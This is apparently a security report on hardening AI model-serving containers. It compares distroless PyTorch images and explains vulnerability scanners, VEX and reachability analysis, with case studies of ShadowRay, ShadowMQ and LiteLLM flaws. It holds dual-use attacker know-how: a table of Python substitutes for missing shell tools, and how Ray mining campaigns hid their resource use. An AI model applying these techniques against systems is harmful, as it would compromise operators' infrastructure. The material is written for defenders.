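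Size comparisons are easy to get wrong because registries often show compressed sizes and local tools show unpacked ones. Chainguard lists its minimal *pytorch* image at 2.88 GB compressed. A third-party copy of the official 2.6.0 image with CUDA 12.6, cnb.cool's *ai-docker-base/pytorch-pytorch*, is listed at 3.05 GiB (about 3.27 GB), apparently also compressed. That makes Chainguard's image only 12% smaller, though the comparison is rough because the PyTorch versions probably differ. Comparing Chainguard's compressed size with the official 2.6.0 image's unpacked size of 6.06 GB would make it seem less than half as large. In the 2024 talk, Hegde said Chainguard's image was half the size of the official one.

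Chainguard's package list for PyTorch 2.7.1 has 93 entries, 22 of which are CUDA packages. One is nvidia-cuda-nvcc, named after Nvidia's compiler for GPU code, a surprising package for an image without a shell. A builder who needs only some of CUDA can install selected parts to keep the image smaller. Sarus' *Creating custom Docker images with CUDA* warns that the default CUDA packages add more than 1 GB. AWS's *Build Custom Images using Base DLC* offers separate CUDA base images with and without compilers.

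NVIDIA's own distroless images don't solve this problem. According to NVIDIA, they cover Python, Node.js, Java, Go and C++, and build on Google's distroless project. NVIDIA's *Python* lists the Python image at 28 MB compressed. That is about a hundredth of the size of Chainguard's PyTorch image, because it contains neither PyTorch nor CUDA. NVIDIA does not support the image for outside customers. It also warns that some of its regular CUDA images may have known vulnerabilities on the day of release because it does not control the base images.

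A small image also doesn't reduce the attack surface of the GPU driver, which stays on the host. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix A*, the GPU Operator, which manages GPUs across a cluster, uses distroless images for its own components but still needs driver images made for a specific operating system. With the settings in both the official image and Chainguard's, NVIDIA's toolkit adds files at startup that normally include `nvidia-smi`, a command-line tool for monitoring GPUs, so a scan of the image won't list it.

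### What an intruder loses, and keeps

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a model server to run one command often uses it to start a shell, which downloads and runs a larger program. In a distroless container, that command fails because there is no shell. The attacker also can't use a package manager to install network scanners or other tools. Trend Micro describes a smaller example, the `base64` command, which turns encoded text back into a program. Attackers on cloud systems use it widely because they expect to find it in every container.

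This should stop many automated attacks, which use the same commands on every target. It is a weaker defence against somebody who adapts to the target, because a PyTorch image has to contain Python:

| Missing command | What an intruder wants it for | Replacement in Python's standard library |
|---|---|---|
| `curl` or `wget` | Downloading more malware | `urllib` |
| `base64` | Decoding a hidden program | `base64` |
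| `nc` | Connecting back to the attacker | `socket` |
| `ls` and `cat` | Finding and reading keys | `os` and `open` |
| `tar` | Packing up stolen files | `tarfile` |

An attacker can pass a whole Python program to the interpreter as a single argument. Someone who gets in through a malicious pickle file or package doesn't need to start the interpreter, since their code is already running in it. The credential stealer in the October LiteLLM image was Python code, so removing the shell from that image would not have protected the provider keys.

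Removing pip helps a little because it stops the easiest way of installing more Python packages, but an intruder can still download a wheel and unpack it. Chainguard's PyTorch 2.7.1 image includes a package called py3-pip-wheel, which contains pip itself as a wheel.

Buyers should also check whether a "shell-less" image has no shell at all. Minimus's image contains Bash. Chainguard's *pytorch* states only that the image has no "full shell". It also lists the settings for an August 2026 build, which starts with a script called `cuda-entrypoint.sh`. Scripts with that ending normally need a shell to run, so the build may contain a small one.

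How an operator starts the container may matter more than whether the image has a shell. The official PyTorch image runs as root, while Chainguard's runs as an ordinary user, which limits the files an intruder can change. Kapelinski and colleagues found that 79.1% of the images they scanned had no dedicated user. An operator can also make the container's file system read-only, with one writable folder for temporary files, and block outgoing connections the server doesn't need. Python code can't get around a block that the host enforces, so the block works whether or not the image has `curl`.

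The command used to start a container can also undo the benefit of a small image. The first PyTorch example in a 2025 version of Chainguard's instructions uses the flag `--privileged`, which gives the container access to the host's devices and removes most of its isolation. An intruder in that container could probably take over the host. Other examples on the same page use only `--gpus all`, which is normally enough for GPU work. The page's suggested settings for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, also run PyTorch as root and allow it to gain further privileges.

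### Debugging without a shell

The most immediate drawback of a distroless image is that an engineer can't open a shell in it when something goes wrong. For example, a model server may run out of GPU memory only under real traffic, and the engineer may want to look at its processes and temporary files before restarting it.

Kubernetes can attach a temporary debug container to the running one:

```
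kubectl debug -it model-server --image=busybox --target=server
```

This starts a second container with BusyBox's tools next to the container called `server`. The engineer can see the server's processes and usually reach its files through them. The tools stay out of the server's image, and an intruder in the server can't start a debug container without cluster credentials. The debug container may need extra permissions to inspect the server's memory. An organisation should decide in advance who may grant them, because otherwise somebody will probably put the shell back in the image during the first serious outage.

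Python is also useful for debugging. A Chainguard tutorial shows that starting the company's PyTorch image without specifying a command opens a Python prompt, where an engineer can check whether PyTorch detects the GPU. Chainguard also sells a development version of the image, with a shell and tools for building and debugging. It is 4.24 GB compressed, 47% larger than the minimal version. A team that keeps the development version in production for convenience loses most of the benefit of switching to a minimal image.

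### Compatibility

Some PyTorch features need tools that a minimal image lacks. `torch.compile`, which speeds up a model by generating code for it while it runs, often needs a C compiler. The official recipe has an optional step that installs one for Triton, the library that generates the GPU code. A server can therefore start normally on a distroless image and fail when it first tries to compile code. The team can add a compiler, which gives intruders another tool, or turn off compilation, which makes the server slower. The team can also compile some code in advance and include it in the image, if the production GPU is the same type as the one used to compile it.

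Chainguard puts its libraries in `/usr/lib`, and PyTorch may not find the GPU if the host supplies CUDA files somewhere else. Chainguard's instructions tell users to add the other folders to a search path. Running as an ordinary user can also prevent a training job from saving its results to a folder on the host. Chainguard's tutorial therefore runs training as root and switches to the ordinary user for serving, which matches the earlier advice to keep the two jobs in separate environments.

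A test run should therefore import PyTorch, load the real model, use the GPU, send the server several kinds of requests, and restart it with an empty cache. Unlike with debloating, a failure usually means a missing package, which the team can add to the recipe.

### Price and reliance on one supplier

A company that builds all its software on one supplier's images depends on that supplier's prices, policies and security. In November 2024 Chainguard changed its free tier and limited some images to certain organisations. In 2026 its PyTorch page still listed a free image, but many tags for specific Python and CUDA versions were available only on request. A free `latest` tag can be awkward in production because it points to a new build whenever the supplier releases one. Chainguard's PyTorch image went from Python 3.13 to 3.14 between its 2.7.1 build and its August 2026 build, and a package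 compiled for 3.13 may not work on 3.14.

Another risk is that the company supplying the images may be sold. By September 2026 a company called Echo was buying Minimus, and customers could not be sure that the new owner would keep the same images, package names and prices.

Competition has lowered the price of basic hardened images. Docker made its hardened images free in December 2025 under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence, and charges for stronger service guarantees, compliance features and custom builds. Because Docker's images are based on Debian and Alpine, they should also be easier to switch away from than images based on a distribution that only one company maintains.

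A supplier of base images is also an attractive target, because an attacker who controlled its build system could reach every customer at once. The images would carry valid signatures, as LiteLLM's did in October. Kapelinski and colleagues found one zlib flaw directly present in 23,013 of the images they studied, and more than 1.1 million other images inherited it from their base images. When a supplier fixes a flaw, downstream images get the fix only if their maintainers rebuild them.

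A team that builds its own minimal image avoids the fee and the dependence on a supplier, but has to do the nightly work itself. The base images in the sketch at the start of this section are easy to replace because only the two `FROM` lines name them, although the Python versions and file locations still have to match. A small team that won't rebuild regularly is probably better off with a supplier's image and automatic updates, because a stripped image left untouched for a year may well have more known vulnerabilities than an ordinary Debian image rebuilt every week.

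## What a low vulnerability count leaves out

Ray is an open-source framework for spreading Python programs across many machines, and AI teams use it to train and serve models too large for one machine. Engineers submit jobs to a Ray cluster through its Jobs API, a web interface on the same port as Ray's dashboard. A job can be any Python program or shell command. For years Ray did not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach the port could run code on the cluster.

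In late 2023 three parties, including the security company Bishop Fox (2023), reported this and four other flaws. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed the other four by version 2.8.1 and left the Jobs API unchanged. The open interface is listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Most people know it as ShadowRay, the name researchers at Oligo Security gave it.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) calls all five reports bugs, not vulnerabilities. Ray is designed to run code that people send it, and its documentation tells operators to keep clusters on a closed network. TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers* quotes Anyscale as calling the lack of authentication "a long-standing design decision" and reports that the company intended to add authentication later as an extra layer of defence.

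This is a coherent position, since plenty of internal tools are designed for networks where everyone is trusted. But a warning in the documentation is weak protection if the standard installation goes against it. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* points out that Ray's guide for Kubernetes encouraged people to expose the dashboard, and that many deployment templates made it listen on every network interface. The industry experts Oligo consulted did not know that the dashboard had a Jobs API.

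### Why scanners could miss it

The dispute affected what scanners reported. The CVE Program marks such a record "disputed" without deciding who is right, and many scanners skip disputed records. In MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022*, the vendor, product and version fields also all contain "n/a". A tool that matches package names against those fields would find no match, even though the description mentions Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. When Oligo looked in early 2024, the flaw was also missing from OSV, the open-source vulnerability database that many scanners use.

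OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists the flaw, marked as disputed and with a Python advisory number from 2026, so a current scanner is more likely to report it. But many teams set their scanner to hide findings that have no fix, so that developers see only problems they can solve by updating. This setting could hide ShadowRay again.

Operators of Ray 2.52.0 and later can require a token from anyone who submits a job, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*. The security company VulnCheck registered a second vulnerability because this protection was off by default. The CVE Program rejected that entry in December 2025, partly because it was not a vulnerability under Anyscale's security model and partly because it overlapped with the first one (NVD, *CVE-2025-34351*, 2025). A scanner that reads only version numbers can't distinguish a cluster that requires tokens from one that accepts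 jobs from anyone.

### What attackers did with Ray

Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers in hundreds of clusters. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and had access to database passwords, SSH keys, cloud accounts and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and Stripe. A stolen Hugging Face token can let a thief replace an organisation's published models, so one badly configured cluster can lead to a supply-chain attack on everyone who downloads those models.

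The first mining program Oligo found dated from 21 February 2024. Oligo thinks the attacks may have begun in September 2023, before anyone published the flaw, because one of the attackers' servers was already accepting connections then. This is weak evidence, since the attackers may have been using it for other attacks. Oligo also valued the computing power at risk, rather than victims' losses, at almost a billion dollars. That would rent about 1,200 machines for a year at the highest price Oligo quotes, $858,480 per machine.

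According to TechTarget, a technology news site, Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation. Both accounts could be true, because Ray is free software and its users had no obligation to tell Anyscale about a break-in, even if they noticed one.

In November 2025 a different group was using the same flaw. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes its campaign, which may have been active since September 2024 and spread from one exposed cluster to the next. The attackers used Ray's scheduler to start their program on every machine in the cluster. They used only about 60% of the processors to avoid attention, hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring, and shut down rival groups' mining programs. On 5 November GitLab removed the account that hosted their malware, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub.

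Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. Exposed servers were not necessarily compromised, and some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. There were probably more honeypots after the publicity of 2024.

A smaller base image would not have kept the attackers out of any of these clusters, because they came in through a feature of Ray itself, but it might have hindered them afterwards. In one case from 2024, the attackers tried to gain full privileges with `sudo` and failed because `sudo` was not installed. The 2025 scripts downloaded the mining program with either `curl` or `wget`, and one of the two was usually present. But the attackers also sent jobs written in Python, and a Ray cluster can't run without Python. Closing the port to outsiders or requiring a login would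 have stopped both campaigns without removing any packages.

### Copied code, host software and ordinary bugs

A flaw in copied code may have no CVE number at all, unlike ShadowRay, which had one that scanners could overlook. In November 2025 Oligo's researchers described a group of flaws in AI inference servers under the name ShadowMQ. These servers split work among processes that exchange messages through the ZeroMQ library. The library's Python version has a convenient function that uses pickle to rebuild any incoming message as a Python object, so whoever sends the message can run code on the receiver. This does little harm while only the server's own processes can connect, but some servers accepted these messages over the network.

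Oligo first found the pattern in Llama Stack, where Meta replaced pickle with JSON in 2024. It then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max server. SGLang's developers noted in a comment that they had adapted their file from vLLM.

Because these projects copied the code instead of sharing it as a library, no single fix or vulnerability record covered them all. Each project had to find and repair the flaw in its own copy. The record for Llama Stack gave scanners no basis for flagging SGLang.

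The next flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was outside the container, in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the host software that gives containers access to GPUs. The security company Wiz disclosed it in July 2025. When the toolkit prepares a container, it runs a step with high privileges on the host, and this step accepted settings from the container's image. Somebody who supplied a malicious image could run code on the host and reach every other container there. Versions up to 1.17.7 had the flaw, and Nvidia fixed it in 1.17.8.

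The risk was greatest for cloud providers that let customers run their own images on shared GPU machines. A company that ran only images it had built was at less risk, unless someone had tampered with a base image. Scanning the container image would not have revealed the flaw, because the toolkit isn't in the image. The operator has to scan and update the host as well.

LiteLLM's flaws in 2026 included an SQL injection, one of the oldest programming errors on the web, in the code that checks whether a caller's key is valid (CVE-2026-42208). In an SQL injection, a program inserts text from a visitor's request into a database command without separating the two, so the visitor can write part of the command. The location made this flaw worse, because the gateway has to run the check before it knows who the caller is, and the database also holds the provider keys.

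The injection flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so users who avoided the March malware by staying on a version just before 1.82.7 still had it. Trimming the software would not have removed the flaw, because a gateway has to check keys. Scanners could report it once the advisory came out, and updating to 1.83.7 fixed it.

A scanner can't report flaws that only a project's maintainers know about. In late 2026 LiteLLM announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had finished examining its code, and that fixes and advisories would follow over three to four weeks. During that time a user's scan could be clean even though LiteLLM already had a list of problems to fix. The vulnerability count would rise when the advisories came out, without the software getting worse.

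### How a scanner arrives at a number

A scanner normally doesn't test whether an attack works. It compares lists, roughly as follows:

1. It unpacks the image and identifies the Linux distribution from a small text file.
2. It reads the distribution's record of installed packages, and the metadata that Python and other languages keep for theirs.
3. It looks up each package in one or more vulnerability databases, usually the distribution's own for system packages and a database such as OSV for Python packages.
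4. It compares the installed version with the range of affected versions.
5. It assigns each match a severity, removes whatever the user has chosen to ignore, and prints the total.

Each step can go wrong:

| Problem | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Someone copies a program into the image without its package record | Too low |
| A Python wheel contains a compiled library that its metadata does not list | Too low |
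| The scanner has no data for the distribution | Too low, and sometimes zero |
| The vulnerability record does not identify a product, as with Ray | Too low |
| The distribution repairs an old version, but the scanner checks only the original project's version number | Too high |
| One source package produces several installed packages, and the scanner lists the same flaw for each | Too high |
| The program never uses the faulty function | Too high as a measure of danger |

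The case in the fifth row is common on Debian and Ubuntu, whose maintainers usually add a security fix to the version they already ship instead of moving to a new one, which could break other software. A scanner needs the distribution's own data to recognise that the package has been fixed. The kernel headers in linux-libc-dev produced hundreds of findings of the last kind listed in one debloated image.

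A scanner can report the right number of flaws but list the wrong ones. If an image has 50 real flaws, and the scanner misses 20 of them and reports 20 others that don't apply, it still reports 50. The team then spends time on 20 false problems and doesn't know about 20 real ones. Two scanners can also report similar totals for the same image but list mostly different flaws, so a buyer learns very little from comparing two suppliers' images if each was checked with a different scanner.

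### VEX statements

A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement is a supplier's machine-readable note on whether a particular flaw applies to a particular product. It gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed, or under investigation. A supplier who chooses "not affected" should add a reason, for example that the product does not contain the faulty code or never runs it. A scanner can read the statement and drop the finding.

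LiteLLM had a critical flaw that suits this well. CVE-2026-35030 let attackers bypass authentication, but only if the operator had turned on a login method based on JSON Web Tokens, which is off by default. A company that ships a gateway with this option off could publish the following statement in OpenVEX, one of several VEX formats:

```json
{
  "vulnerability": {"name": "CVE-2026-35030"},
  "products": [{"@id": "pkg:oci/our-gateway"}],
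  "status": "not_affected",
  "justification": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path"
}
```

A VEX statement that a flaw can't be exploited because an option is turned off saves every customer from investigating the same false alarm. But the statement becomes false for any customer who turns the option on, and that customer's scanner will go on hiding the flaw. A VEX statement about configuration is safe only if the customer can't change the configuration or the supplier clearly states what it assumed.

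The people who write VEX statements usually benefit from a low count. Anyscale's position on Ray is in effect a VEX statement, "not affected on a closed network", but thousands of clusters were not on closed networks. Tools that apply or generate VEX data are also immature. *VEXed by VEX Tools* (Churakova and Ekstedt, 2025) ran several of them on the same container images and found little agreement among the results. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so it shows that some of the tools must be wrong but not which ones.

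### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis checks whether the program can ever run the faulty function. It can be used to check the supplier's claim or in place of it. A static tool reads the code and builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, then looks for a path from the program's starting point to the flaw. A dynamic tool observes the program as it runs and, like debloating, can miss rare cases that the test run doesn't trigger.

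In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation in the Maven Ecosystem*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) analysed about three million Java packages. About a third of the packages relied on something with a known vulnerability when every transitive dependency was counted, but fewer than 1% had a call path to the vulnerable code. If AI servers are at all similar, most findings in a typical scan concern code that the server never runs.

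Results for Python and Java may not be very similar, because Python is harder to analyse. A Python program can choose a function by name while it runs, as the YOLO models do with `getattr`, and much of PyTorch is compiled C++ and GPU code that a Python tool can't follow. In *PyCG*, Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues (2021) tested their tool for building Python call graphs. About 99% of the calls the tool reported were real, but it found only about 70% of the calls that existed.

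Missed calls matter more as paths get longer. If a tool finds each call with probability 0.7, and the path from the server's entry point to a flaw has three calls, the chance that it finds the whole path is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

This is only a rough guide, because in practice the misses aren't independent and there may be several paths to the same flaw. Still, a "reachable" result from such a tool is good evidence that a call path exists, while "not reachable" is much weaker evidence that none does. It makes sense to fix reachable flaws first and keep the others on the list for the next routine update.

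A reachable function also isn't necessarily exploitable. An attacker has to control its input and have network access to the system. A call graph for Ray's Jobs API would look the same on a closed network as on the open internet.

### The rise in known vulnerabilities in 2026

The number of known vulnerabilities grew so fast in 2026 that a new scan would soon find more than an old one had. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes a measurable part of this growth to AI. Its main figures, as given in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), are 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August.

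*Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, counts flaws directly from the CVE Program's published records. Its figures nearly triple, from 4,275 in January to 12,252 in August, while Google's slightly more than double. Epoch AI dates each flaw by the publication of its CVE record. Google may date some by an earlier public announcement, which would move them from August into previous months.

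Google's other figures fit that explanation. Google reported that one in 431 of the year's disclosed vulnerabilities had been exploited. If this refers to the 141 exploited vulnerabilities it counted from January to August, it counted about 60,800 disclosures in those eight months. That is 7% more than Epoch's 56,911, even though Google's figure for August is lower than Epoch's.

The sources also differ on when the 2026 count passed 100,000. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck counted 100,222 on the afternoon of 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU had only 97,664 the next morning. Epoch's monthly figures add up to 88,834 by the end of October and 106,057 by the end of November. If the November records came out at an even pace, Epoch's count passed 100,000 around the 20th. Trackers can differ in how they treat withdrawn records and in whether "2026" means the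 year of publication or the year in the CVE number, but a gap of a week hardly matters here. For all of 2025, CVE.ICU's total was 48,150 and Epoch's was 47,801.

Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the 2026 vulnerability total. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites a September projection of 96,000. The actual number passed both before December.

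VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives most of the increase. Anthropic's Project Glasswing accounts for little of it directly. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, and the rest came from many other companies and researchers. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that the organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs and GitHub now publishes more advisories. Some of the growth therefore comes from recording flaws that people already knew about.

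Sources disagree on whether the new flaws are more severe. Trend Micro finds that the share rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. In Epoch's data, that share rose from 8.3% in 2025 to 10.7% in the first eleven months of 2026. Trend Micro may be comparing a longer period or using different scores. Google uses its own risk ratings and found that half of the flaws it thought AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's researchers think this is largely because people choose to point AI tools at sensitive software.

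### How many flaws attackers use

Counts of exploited vulnerabilities vary even more than counts of known ones:

| Who counts | What they count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Exploitation that its own analysts track | 127 | 141, January to August |
| VulnCheck | First evidence of exploitation from any of many sources | 884 | 495, January to June |
| CISA | Additions to its official catalogue | 224 | 324, to 27 November |

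VulnCheck's figures come from Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted the entries in the US agency's catalogue. VulnCheck's total is much larger than Google's, partly because it includes many attacks on small products. Content management systems made up a third of its list in the first half of 2026, largely because of WordPress plugins. In an earlier report, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its figures cover only the exploitation it tracks and may change as past incidents come to light.

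Comparing 141 with 127 also understates the increase, because the first figure covers eight months and the second covers twelve. Google's figures average 17.6 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2026 and 10.6 in 2025, a rise of about two-thirds. VulnCheck's monthly average rose by only 12%. In late July, Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, found no rise in CISA's catalogue, but by late November the catalogue had grown 45% faster than in 2025.

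All three counts show growth, but whether it kept up with disclosures depends on the count. Exploitation in Google's data grew nearly as fast as published vulnerabilities, whose monthly average in Epoch's data was 79% higher from January to August than in 2025. In VulnCheck's data, exploited vulnerabilities rose 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while published ones rose 45%. The ratio of exploited to published vulnerabilities fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

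### Two ways to read the figures

Every unneeded package therefore creates more work than it used to, because someone has to read each finding and decide what to do about it. Epoch's total for November 2026 was 4.3 times the monthly average for 2025. If a team's unneeded packages used to bring in ten new findings a month, and each took half an hour to check, they would bring in 43 at the new rate, and the work would grow from 5 hours a month to more than 21. The team could avoid all of this work by removing the packages once.

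Removal also works against flaws that nobody has announced yet, and it doesn't depend on how quickly a team can update. That matters more as attackers speed up. Google saw a group exploit a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Nobody knows in advance which of 100,000 vulnerabilities attackers will choose, which is a good reason to have as few of them as possible.

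This calculation is weak because it assumes that findings grow evenly across vendors. According to Greig, a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of the year's disclosures. Few of those flaws will be in a PyTorch image. The increase in an AI team's work could be far less than 4.3 times, or more if researchers turn their tools on the libraries the team uses.

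The other conclusion is that effort should go to the few flaws that are reachable and under attack. By Google's count, attackers exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck found that attackers targeted about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026. That is almost the same as the 196 and 194 it gives for 2024 and 2025, despite the surge in disclosures. Attackers seem to have limited time too, and they choose software that is exposed to the internet and gives them something valuable.

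AI software fits this pattern. In those six months, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 28 flaws in AI products, including model-building tools, gateways, agents and workflow automation, which people install on purpose and then expose. Google counted 212 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in serving software such as vLLM, Ollama and LiteLLM. Nearly a quarter came from interfaces without authentication or from server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests on the attacker's behalf. A gateway that accepts requests from anyone is a more urgent problem than unused system libraries.

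Lists of exploited vulnerabilities leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Attackers ran cryptocurrency mining software on Ray clusters for months before anyone reported it. Garrity also cautions that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so it is too early to know how many of the 2026 vulnerabilities attackers will use.

On present evidence, the second reading is more useful for preventing break-ins, and the first is mainly about workload. ShadowRay, ShadowMQ and LiteLLM's injection flaw all involved software that the victims or users needed. But there are only a few such cases, and they are the ones that became famous.

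Better data could settle much of this, and the most useful would be a set of investigated break-ins at organisations that run AI servers. Each record would need to show which component let the attacker in, whether the workload needed it, whether the attacker could reach it from outside, and whether a scanner had already reported the flaw. If 40 of 200 break-ins came through components that the server never used, removing those components could have prevented up to a fifth of them. If only two did, removing unused components would be worth doing only for the hours it saves. VulnCheck's 28 AI flaws can't be used to estimate this share, because a list of flaws in AI products leaves out any attack that came through an ordinary library underneath.

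Following the vulnerabilities of 2026 for another two years would also help. If attackers eventually exploit 1.4% of the 106,057 that Epoch had counted by the end of November, or almost 1,500, the case for removing unneeded packages would be much stronger. If the number exploited stays near 2025's 884, attackers are probably limited by time or interest, and extra disclosures mostly create work for defenders. A team can measure its own workload by recording for a few months how many findings concern packages its server never uses and how long it spends on them.
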